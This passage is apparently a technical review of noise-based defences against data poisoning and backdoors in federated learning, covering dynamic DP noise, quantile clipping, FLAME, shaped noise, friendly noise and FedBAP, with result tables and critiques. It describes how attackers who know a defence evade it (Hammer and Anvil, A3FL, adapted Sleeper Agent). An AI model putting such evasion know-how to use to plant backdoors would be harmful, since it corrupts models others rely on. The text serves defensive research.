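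The choice of clipping bound also matters less with measured sensitivity. In federated training on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 32, accuracy fell to 18.9% with fixed noise but was 64.7% with measured sensitivity. Very tight bounds still reduced accuracy, to 43.9% at a bound of 0.5, because clipping removes part of the gradient before the client measures sensitivity.

### Results with poisoned data

Wei and colleagues then tested the scheme against targeted poisoning, apparently label flipping. The table gives their results with 10% of clients malicious and names each attack by the wrong label. Each cell shows accuracy on the victim class, followed by accuracy on the other classes. (They report micro F1 scores, which equal accuracy when every image has one label.)

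| Wrong label | No attack, no noise | Attack, no noise | Attack, dynamic noise | Attack, dynamic noise and outlier removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle boot | 97.0% / 88.4% | 44.9% / 88.3% | 85.3% / 87.7% | 95.6% / 88.1% |
| Shirt | 92.5% / 88.9% | 51.6% / 88.8% | 82.5% / 86.4% | 86.9% / 68.0% |
| Truck | 88.1% / 72.6% | 50.3% / 72.7% | 78.7% / 68.0% | 87.1% / 68.0% |
| Cat | 78.4% / 73.8% | 40.3% / 73.8% | 69.6% / 70.7% | 73.9% / 71.9% |
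| Jennifer Aniston | 68.7% / 69.6% | 46.8% / 69.6% | 60.5% / 67.5% | 67.8% / 69.1% |
| Tiger Woods | 70.6% / 69.4% | 51.1% / 69.3% | 60.9% / 67.0% | 67.7% / 68.2% |

The victim class in the truck attack on CIFAR-10 was probably automobiles, as in the group's other experiments. Dynamic noise raised accuracy on that class from 50.3% to 78.7%, and removing outlying updates raised it further to 87.1%, almost the level without an attack. Accuracy on the other classes fell from 72.7% to 68.0%. The noise caused this loss, since accuracy fell by the same amount without an attack. Across the six attacks, noise alone recovered between half and four fifths of the victim class's lost accuracy.

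These results show that dynamic noise can weaken the attacks. Wei and colleagues also call it significantly more effective against poisoning than constant noise, but their table has no results for constant noise. The earlier accuracy comparison can't replace those results because its noise started at about 24, compared with 5 in the poisoning test, and its undefended CIFAR-10 model was less accurate. A fair test would run fixed and dynamic noise against the same attackers, with the fixed noise set to match the accuracy of dynamic noise on the other classes.

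The table also has no results for outlier removal without noise. Outlier removal uses principal component analysis to separate honest updates from poisoned ones, and noise makes that separation harder. Removal alone might therefore have protected the victim class as well, without the loss on the other classes.

Some of the figures are probably misprints. In the shirt attack, the other classes score 86.4% with noise but 68.0% once the server also removes outliers, even though removal raises or maintains this score in every other attack. The 68.0% is the same whether 0%, 5% or 10% of clients are malicious. It also appears in both noise columns of the truck attack at all three levels, so someone may have copied it into the wrong cells. The effect of adding outlier removal on this score is therefore uncertain for both attacks.

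### The noise left in the last rounds

By design, the noise is smallest in the last rounds, when label flipping is most likely to affect the finished model. Wei and colleagues added outlier removal for this reason. Their table does not separate early attacks from late ones.

The earlier example of 90 honest gradients and ten poisoned ones shows how much protection remains late in training, when the honest gradients have length 0.5 and the poisoned ones have length 4. Suppose now that each gradient comes from a different client, and each client adds its own noise with a noise scale of 1 and a clipping bound of 4.

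| | Fixed noise | Dynamic noise | Dynamic noise, attackers add none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest gradients, total | at most 45 | at most 45 | at most 45 |
| Poisoned gradients, total | at most 40 | at most 40 | at most 40 |
| Noise in one direction, total | 40 | 13.5 | 4.7 |

Dynamic noise is a third of the size of fixed noise here, so the signal-to-noise ratio is three times as high for both clean and poisoned gradients. A falling noise scale would raise both ratios further, since halving $\sigma_t$ halves the noise without changing the gradients.

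Most of the remaining noise comes from the malicious clients, whose large gradients give them a high sensitivity. Wei and colleagues assume that attackers change only their data and otherwise follow the procedure. If the attackers do not add noise, the poison is more than eight times as large as the noise in its direction.

The measurement also affects honest clients with unusual data. A correctly labelled photograph that the model gets badly wrong has a large gradient, which raises the noise for its whole batch. The smaller noise benefits common examples most and may do little for rare ones.

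Outlier removal is better suited to the last rounds, because the noise is smaller then and hides less of the difference between honest and poisoned updates. It is therefore reasonable to combine the two defences, relying more on noise early and more on outlier removal late. Attackers can still try to make their updates resemble honest ones.

### How a measured sensitivity can leak

The accuracy gain depends mostly on scaling the noise to measured sensitivity, which undermines the privacy guarantee. The size of the noise can itself reveal private data, as Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011) explain in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*.

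Their example is the median of a list of numbers. Suppose five people report the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, where each value must be between 0 and 100. The median is 0, and changing any one value leaves it at 0, so its sensitivity to a single change is zero. Noise proportional to that sensitivity is also zero, and the published answer is exactly 0. If one of the zeros becomes 100, the list is 0, 0, 0, 100, 100. The median is still 0, but one more change could move it to 100, so the noise is large and the published answer is almost never exactly 0. Anyone who sees an answer other than 0 can rule out the first list. The two lists differ in a single record, and differential privacy should hide that difference.

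The same problem arises with gradients. Suppose every gradient in a batch has length 0.5 except one, which has length 4. The noise then has a standard deviation of $4\sigma_t$ in each weight, but removing that record would reduce it to $0.5\sigma_t$. In a model with a million weights, the total length of the noise varies by less than 0.1% from one draw to the next, so an observer who sees the noisy gradient can tell from the eightfold difference whether the batch contained the unusual record. An epsilon of 0.82 should limit the change in any outcome's probability to a factor of about 2.3, apart from delta, but adding this record raises the probability of seeing the longer noise from almost 0 to almost 1.

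The privacy proof in *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* does not cover this case. It uses the same value of $S$ for both datasets, although the record missing from one of them can change $S$. It also assumes strong convexity, which neural networks generally lack. The reported epsilon values are therefore not valid guarantees, and the limits that group privacy places on poisoning do not apply. The noise can still hinder particular attacks, as the reconstruction tests showed. A decay schedule that does not use measured sensitivity avoids the problem with $S$, because the developer fixes the schedule before seeing the data.

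Nissim and colleagues offer a remedy called smooth sensitivity. Write $LS(y)$ for the largest change that altering one record of dataset $y$ can make to the result, and $d(x,y)$ for the number of records in which $x$ and $y$ differ. The smooth sensitivity of $x$ is

$$S^*(x) = \max_y\, LS(y)\,e^{-\beta\, d(x,y)}.$$

Smooth sensitivity accounts for nearby datasets as well as the actual one, so changing one record can multiply it by at most $e^{\beta}$. The size of the noise then reveals little about any individual.

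However, smooth sensitivity would save little noise in DP-SGD. Even if every gradient in the batch is short, a record outside the batch could have a gradient as long as the clipping bound $C$. Replacing a record with that one would change the sum by close to $C$ or more. The sensitivity is therefore never much below $C$, whatever the batch contains, and the only way to reduce it is to lower $C$.

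### Clipping at a private quantile

*Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) presents a private way to do this, which adjusts the clipping bound so that a chosen share $\gamma$ of client updates falls below it. The default $\gamma$ is one half, which places the bound at the median update length.

In each round, a client clips its update to the current bound $C_t$ and sends one extra bit, which is 1 if the update was already short enough and 0 if it needed clipping. The server adds noise to the sum of these bits and divides by the expected number of clients to get an estimate $\tilde{b}_t$ of the share below the bound. It then sets the next bound:

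$$C_{t+1} = C_t \exp\!\left(-\eta_C(\tilde{b}_t - \gamma)\right).$$

Andrew and colleagues use $\eta_C = 0.2$. With a target of 50%, the bound falls by about 6% in a round where 80% of updates are below it, and rises by about 10% in a round where every update needs clipping. They recommend starting with a low bound, because a high one adds a lot of noise before it has time to fall.

The noise on the updates is proportional to the clipping bound $C_t$, so it shrinks when the updates do. Unlike the measured sensitivity $S$, this bound depends only on the noisy results of earlier rounds, and clipping enforces it for every possible update. Estimating the quantile uses a little of the privacy budget. With 100 clients and a noise multiplier of 1, the server needs to add only 0.5% more noise to the updates to keep the same guarantee.

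On five of six federated tasks, clipping at the median worked as well as the best fixed bound the researchers could find afterwards. The bound also grows if updates grow during training, so the method does not assume that they shrink.

*Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* compared quantile clipping with dynamic noise, starting from $C = 4$ and $\sigma = 6$. Quantile clipping reached 97.6% accuracy on digits, 63.1% on CIFAR-10 and 65.9% on faces. Dynamic noise with decay scored 0.7 to 2.4 points higher, but without a valid epsilon, the comparison does not show that it is more accurate at the same level of privacy. Dynamic noise also prevented image reconstruction in these tests, while quantile clipping did not.

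### What a falling clipping bound does to poison

Quantile clipping has an advantage over dynamic noise against poisoning because it also shortens the poisoned updates. Suppose the server now clips whole updates from the same 90 honest and ten malicious clients. If the honest updates shrink to length 0.5 and the clipping bound falls with them, the malicious clients can contribute at most 5 in total instead of 40, while the honest ones can still contribute 45. The attackers' share of the total returns to 10%.

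Attackers can influence the bound, but only slightly when they are few. If 10% of clients always report that their updates needed clipping, the bound settles where about 56% of honest updates are below it, instead of 50%. With 40% malicious clients, this rises to 83%, and if more than half are malicious, the bound can keep growing.

Quantile clipping does not solve the problem of a repeated push. In the simplified model, lowering the clipping bound shrinks the poison and the noise by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. Andrew and colleagues measured accuracy without attackers, so their experiments do not show how much quantile clipping would help against poisoning.

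### Schedules from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on adaptive noise has focused on accuracy and privacy. In *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026), the server adjusts the clipping bound using the lengths of client updates, and the noise changes in proportion to the bound. *PAC-DP* (2026) gives clients different bounds to suit their privacy budgets. It criticises earlier adaptive methods, including quantile clipping, for lacking a principled link between the clipping bound and epsilon.

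*An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) varies clipping and noise by round and by layer. On a regression task, the adaptive mechanism reached the target score at an epsilon of about 0.1, while a static version reached it at 0.4. The paper evaluates accuracy, privacy, convergence and efficiency, but not poisoning.

The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes a related method that changes the privacy budget and noise scale during training. It recommends the method mainly against eavesdropping, but says that adjusting the noise at every step complicates training. Wei and colleagues' 2024 results therefore remain the most direct evidence on shrinking noise as a defence against poisoning.

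## Noise set by the updates received or aimed at particular directions

Noise schedules adjust the noise to the length of the gradients, mainly to preserve accuracy and privacy. A few schemes instead set the noise, or deliberately change the training images, to counter poisoning.

### FLAME: filter and clip before adding noise

FLAME, which did well as a detector when the clients' noise was weak, also adds noise of its own. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, designed it for a server that has no training data and so cannot find a suitable noise level by trial, as Sun and colleagues did. In each round, the server takes these steps:

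1. Compare the directions of every pair of client models.
2. Find a group of similar models that contains more than half of the clients, and discard all the others.
3. Measure the length of every client's update, including the discarded ones, and take the median, $S_t$.
4. Clip the remaining updates to length $S_t$ and average them.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\lambda S_t$ to every weight.

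If $L$ updates pass the filter, the new model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta_l \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{S_t}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}\right) + z_t, \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \lambda^2 S_t^2 I).$$

Nguyen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 for photographs and text, and to 0.01 for network traffic. With a median update length of 2 and $\lambda = 0.001$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.002 in each weight. The noise shrinks during training because honest updates get shorter. As long as attackers are a minority, they cannot push the median outside the range of honest lengths.

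Filtering updates before adding noise is meant to reduce the amount of noise needed. Strongly poisoned updates tend to point away from honest ones, so the filter removes them. Scaling up an update does not change its direction, so the filter can still detect it, and clipping removes the extra length. The poisoned updates that remain resemble honest ones, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that these carry weaker backdoors, which a little noise can remove.

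The FLAME paper reports tests on Reddit posts, CIFAR-10 and traffic from smart-home devices. In the traffic test, the attacker wanted the model to accept malware traffic as normal. The attackers kept their models close to honest ones to avoid detection. Each table cell gives backdoor success, then clean accuracy.

| Data | No defence | Clipping and noise only | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 100% / 22.6% | 14.0% / 18.9% | 0% / 22.3% |
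| CIFAR-10 | 81.9% / 89.8% | 0% / 78.9% | 0% / 91.9% |
| Network traffic | 100% / 100% | 14.8% / 82.3% | 0% / 99.8% |

FLAME lowers clean accuracy more against some other attacks. Against the edge-case backdoors of Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, it cut backdoor success on CIFAR-10 from 42.8% to 4.0%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 84.3% to 79.3%.

### How much of the protection comes from the noise

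One experiment used the network traffic to measure how much noise the server needs before and after the other steps. In each round, 40 of the 100 clients were malicious.

| Standard deviation of noise | Noise only | Filtering and noise | Filtering, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

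Without filtering, the noise level had to reach 0.10 to eliminate the backdoor, and at that level the model was wrong on almost half of ordinary inputs. With filtering, a noise level of 0.01 was enough to eliminate it. But the experiment has no result for filtering without noise, so it does not show that any noise was needed after filtering. In another test on network traffic, only unpoisoned models passed the filter, so there was no backdoor left for the noise to remove.

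In two tests, the full method prevented backdoors even though poisoned models got past the filter. On CIFAR-10, about 14% of the models that passed the filter were poisoned, yet the backdoor never worked. In the other test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a random 5% to 20% of its data so that no clear gap separated honest from poisoned models. The filter made things worse, raising the share of poisoned models from 40% to about two thirds. The backdoor always worked with filtering alone and never worked with the full method. Nguyen and colleagues credit the noise, but the full method also added clipping, and the test does not separate their effects.

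They also tried a simpler combination of a different filter, a fixed clipping bound of 1.0 and fixed noise of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, backdoor success was 51.9% and accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 0% and 89.9% for FLAME. Since all three parts differed from FLAME's, this result does not show how much the adaptive noise contributed.

A rough calculation suggests that the noise cannot hide a coordinated push. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the noise has a standard deviation of $0.001S_t$ in any one direction. One malicious update among 50 that pass the filter can move the average by $0.02S_t$, or 20 times that standard deviation. Across the CIFAR-10 model's 2.7 million weights, however, the noise has a length of about $1.6S_t$, which is longer than a typical update, as in the simplified model of a repeated push.

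The formal argument for FLAME does not fill this gap. Nguyen and colleagues reason that a sufficiently private model cannot contain a backdoor, and they take $\lambda$ from a standard privacy formula:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}.$$

Their settings correspond to epsilons between 395 and 4,191, which are so large that group privacy gives no useful bound even for one poisoned record. The formula is valid only for epsilons below 1. The exact median sets the size of the noise, so that size can leak information, as it does with measured sensitivity.

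### FLAME against stronger attackers

FLAME fails once half or more of the clients are malicious, because the largest group of similar models no longer comes mainly from honest clients. With fewer attackers, it withstood several evasion attempts in the original tests, including planting several backdoors at once and adding noise to poisoned models.

FLAME did worse in later tests. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the attackers full knowledge of the defence and let them see the honest updates before sending their own. On CIFAR-10, two malicious clients out of 20 raised backdoor success to about 56%, and eight raised it to 98%, with clean accuracy still near 80%. FLAME was weak against many attackers whose updates each differed only slightly from honest ones, which fits the calculation above. The tests were a deliberate worst case, since few real attackers could see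 the honest updates.

Having the server fine-tune the model on 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the training data, restored the protection. With eight attackers, backdoor success then fell to about 14%, and clean accuracy fell to 75%. This requires the server to have clean data, which FLAME was designed not to need.

Attackers with less information can also succeed if the clients' data differ. *FedBAP* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) retested FLAME on CIFAR-10 with 10% of clients malicious. The tests used a fixed trigger, an optimised trigger (A3FL) and an attack that poisons only the layers most important to the backdoor (LP). The table shows average backdoor success over the last 20 of 200 rounds.

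| Attack | FLAME, even data | FLAME, uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 3.5% | 93.4% |
| Optimised trigger (A3FL) | 3.9% | 100% |
| Selected layers (LP) | 89.6% | 95.6% |

Nguyen and colleagues had found no successful backdoors at any degree of unevenness, but they measured a single round near the end of training. Repeated poisoning over many rounds is a harder test, which could explain the difference.

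The filter also has to compare individual models, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents, so Nguyen and colleagues built a version with two servers. Each client splits its model into two parts that reveal nothing on their own, and the servers run the defence together without either one seeing a model. The clients have to trust that the servers will not collude. With 100 clients and the Reddit model of about 20 million weights, one round took the servers about six hours.

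### Noise that differs by direction

Equal noise in every direction is wasteful if the poison can do harm in only a few. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, therefore let the noise vary by direction. A covariance matrix $S$ sets its shape: along a direction $u$ of length 1, the noise has variance $u^\top S u$. In two dimensions, for instance,

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

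gives a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second.

They applied this to a simple task, estimating the mean $\mu$ of a stream of data points. After each new point $z_t$, the procedure updates its estimate $\theta_t$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_t + \eta z_t + \eta B w_t, \qquad w_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad S = BB^\top.$$

Each point has a fixed probability of coming from an attacker, who can watch the whole process and choose any point within a set distance of the true mean $\mu$. The attacker tries to maximize the average squared error, $\ell(\theta) = \lVert \theta - \mu \rVert^2$.

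The certificate limits this average for every attack strategy, including those that react to the estimates. For any function $V$ of the estimate, the long-run average error is at most

$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\Big(\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[V(\theta')] - V(\theta)\Big),$$

where $\theta'$ is the next estimate and $z$ is the attacker's point. The bound holds because, once the process has settled, the changes in $V$ average out to zero. The average error therefore equals the average of the expression in brackets, which cannot exceed its maximum. With a quadratic $V$ and normally distributed data, a computer can find the tightest such bound efficiently.

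Bose and colleagues compared no noise, equal noise in all directions and shaped noise on a 20-dimensional version of this task. They chose the noise covariance matrix by minimising a weighted sum of the harm from the noise and the certified error under attack on ten random data distributions, then tested it on 50 new distributions. They report that their defence did much better than no defence across different learning rates and shares of poisoned data.

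That result is hard to reconcile with their equations. The noise in the update rule is independent of the data and averages to zero, so for any given sequence of data points it adds its own variance to the expected squared error. An attacker who can see the noise can also ignore it, so noise should not reduce the worst-case error. The certificate also includes the term $\eta^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(AS)$, which grows with the noise because $A$ is positive definite. Taken literally, their tuning rule should choose no noise. The published equations may omit something, but as it stands the experiment is weak evidence that shaped noise counters poisoning.

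The paper's other experiments, which train linear models to classify images and predict ratings of a language model's answers, do not test shaped noise. Their defence is a learning rate and a penalty on large weights. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work. The size of the covariance matrix would be an obstacle there, because it has 210 distinct entries in 20 dimensions but about 500 billion for a model with a million weights.

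### Friendly noise on training images

Clean-label attacks depend on small, precise changes to images. A defender can try to disrupt these changes by altering the images again. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) found that a model's output varies sharply around poisoned images, so even a slight further change can make the poison ineffective.

Their defence trains the model for five passes, then computes a fixed change $\nu_i$ for each training image $x_i$:

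$$\nu_i = \arg\min_{\lVert \nu \rVert_\infty \le 16}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x_i+\nu)\,\Vert\, f(x_i)\big) - \beta\lVert \nu \rVert_2.$$

The first term measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change, and the second rewards a larger $\nu$. The limit of 16 applies to each pixel, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The resulting "friendly" noise changes an image as much as possible where the model is insensitive and leaves the sensitive areas almost untouched. For the rest of training, the defence also adds fresh random noise to each image on every pass.

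Liu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against Gradient Matching, a clean-label attack that alters training images so that their gradients resemble those of a mislabelled target. The attacker could alter 1% of the training images, changing each pixel by up to 16 levels.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 93.5% |
| DP-SGD | 5% | 75.7% |
| Friendly noise only, up to 32 | 10% | 91.7% |
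| Random noise only, +32 or −32 | 5% | 89.3% |
| Random noise only, uniform from −32 to 32 | 0% | 91.6% |
| Friendly noise up to 16, random noise of +16 or −16 | 0% | 91.5% |

Adding noise to the images stopped the attack and reduced accuracy much less than DP-SGD did. Uniform random noise alone did just as well, so the friendly noise may not have been necessary. Each defence had only 20 trials, so one extra success raises the rate by five percentage points, and the test cannot show which of the better defences is best.

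The combination stopped some other attacks less completely. The success rate of Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack that makes imperceptible changes to the training images, fell from 83.5% to 21.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.8%. Against the attack of Shafahi and colleagues, with only the last layer retrained, the success rate fell from 100% to 30% and clean accuracy from 92.1% to 79.1%.

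An attacker who knows the defence can prepare poison that survives typical noise. Liu and colleagues adapted Sleeper Agent to do this, using random noise and friendly noise from earlier runs. Its success rate rose from 21.5% to 30.5%, but each figure has an uncertainty of about nine points, so the rise may be due to chance. An attack needs to work against only most patterns of random noise, so Liu and colleagues' argument that an attacker cannot prepare for every pattern does not rule out such attacks.

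Later papers, including *Mendata* (2023) and *HINT* (2023), adopted friendly noise as a standard comparison. *HINT* concentrates its own noise on the most influential pixels. Other recent defences try to remove the attacker's changes. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) cleans the training images with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The paper describes this as by far the most effective existing defence, but notes that current attacks do not fully use the changes they are allowed. Friendly noise may therefore do worse against future attacks than against those of 2022.

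*PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) rebuilds each image from a limited set of learned codes, which discards fine detail along with the poison. It reports attack success of at most 1.64% and clean accuracy of 91% to 95%.

All these methods target small changes to images. Friendly noise is not designed to counter wrong labels or large visible triggers, which Liu and colleagues expect manual or automatic checks to catch.

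### FedBAP: training on imitation triggers

FedBAP also changes training images, but with a pattern modelled on the attacker's trigger. It relies on the fact that a small patch is enough to make a backdoored model assign any image to the target class, whereas other classes need much larger changes.

Halfway through training, each client searches for the smallest patch that makes the current model choose each class, and keeps the smallest one overall. The patch consists of a mask $M$, which marks its position, and a pattern $\Delta$. Adding it to an image $x$ gives

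$$A(x) = (1-M)\,x + M\Delta.$$

The server averages the clients' masks and keeps the pixels where the average is at least 0.5. Each client then fills this area with a new pattern that changes the model's internal representation as much as possible. In every later round, clients add this patch to their own images and train on them with the correct labels, which teaches the model to ignore that part of the image.

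The model soon learns to do this, so its error on the patched images falls and the training signal weakens. The server therefore multiplies that error by a scaling factor, which it adjusts every round based on recent changes in the error. The factor changes how strongly the model learns from the patched images, while the patch stays the same.

On unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data, Yan and colleagues cut backdoor success to 1.6% for the fixed trigger, 2.3% for LP and 2.4% for A3FL, from over 90% in each case. They also tested the parts separately against the fixed trigger:

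| Version | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.9% | 85.8% |
| No adaptive scaling | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| Random pattern inside the mask | 2.3% | 89.2% |
| Full method | 1.6% | 90.0% |

The defence worked only with adaptive scaling, and the carefully chosen pattern hardly mattered once the mask was in place. Clean accuracy rose even when the defence failed, so the gain probably comes from extra training. FedBAP makes ten passes over each client's data per round on top of the usual two. On the clothing pictures, where the defence ran only for the last 15 of 100 rounds, accuracy fell by one to two points.

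The scaling also needs tuning. When 40% of clients were malicious and used the A3FL attack, the backdoor tended to return at step sizes below 3, while a step size of 4 noticeably reduced accuracy. Yan and colleagues used a step size of 1 by default but raised it for LP and A3FL when they varied the number of attackers. Someone running a real server would have to choose the step size without knowing the attack or being able to measure the backdoor's success.

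They did not test attackers who know the rule. Such attackers could send false masks or error values, or choose a backdoor without a compact trigger. For example, the rare aeroplanes in Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues' attack have no patch for the clients to find.

### What each scheme needs

The schemes depend on different information and assumptions about the attacker.

| Scheme | Information needed | Assumption about the attack | Result against attackers who know the rule |
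|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Individual client models | Fewer than half of clients are malicious | Held in the original tests, failed in those of Fenaux and colleagues |
| Shaped noise | Typical distributions of clean data | Poison stays within a set distance of the mean | Certificate for mean estimation only |
| Friendly noise | The training images | Small changes to images, correct labels | Attack success rose slightly, within the uncertainty |
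| FedBAP | Masks and errors from clients | A compact trigger at a fixed position | Not tested |

Friendly noise suits centralised training, where the developer can change every image. In federated learning, malicious clients could leave the noise off their poisoned images. FedBAP relies on honest clients to carry out most of the defence. Its server uses only averages of masks, errors and updates, so FedBAP could in principle run with secure aggregation.

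None of the four provides a useful privacy guarantee as tested. A developer could train with DP-SGD on images that carry friendly noise, but would also have to use private training for the model that computes the noise, because that model learns from every image. Adding more noise after FLAME's filter would not be enough by itself, because the filter discards updates based on their exact values.

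In *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, Forough and Haddadi (2026) adjust the noise when the model answers queries, based on its uncertainty about each one. They designed and tested this method to hide which records were in the training data, so their results are not evidence about poisoning.
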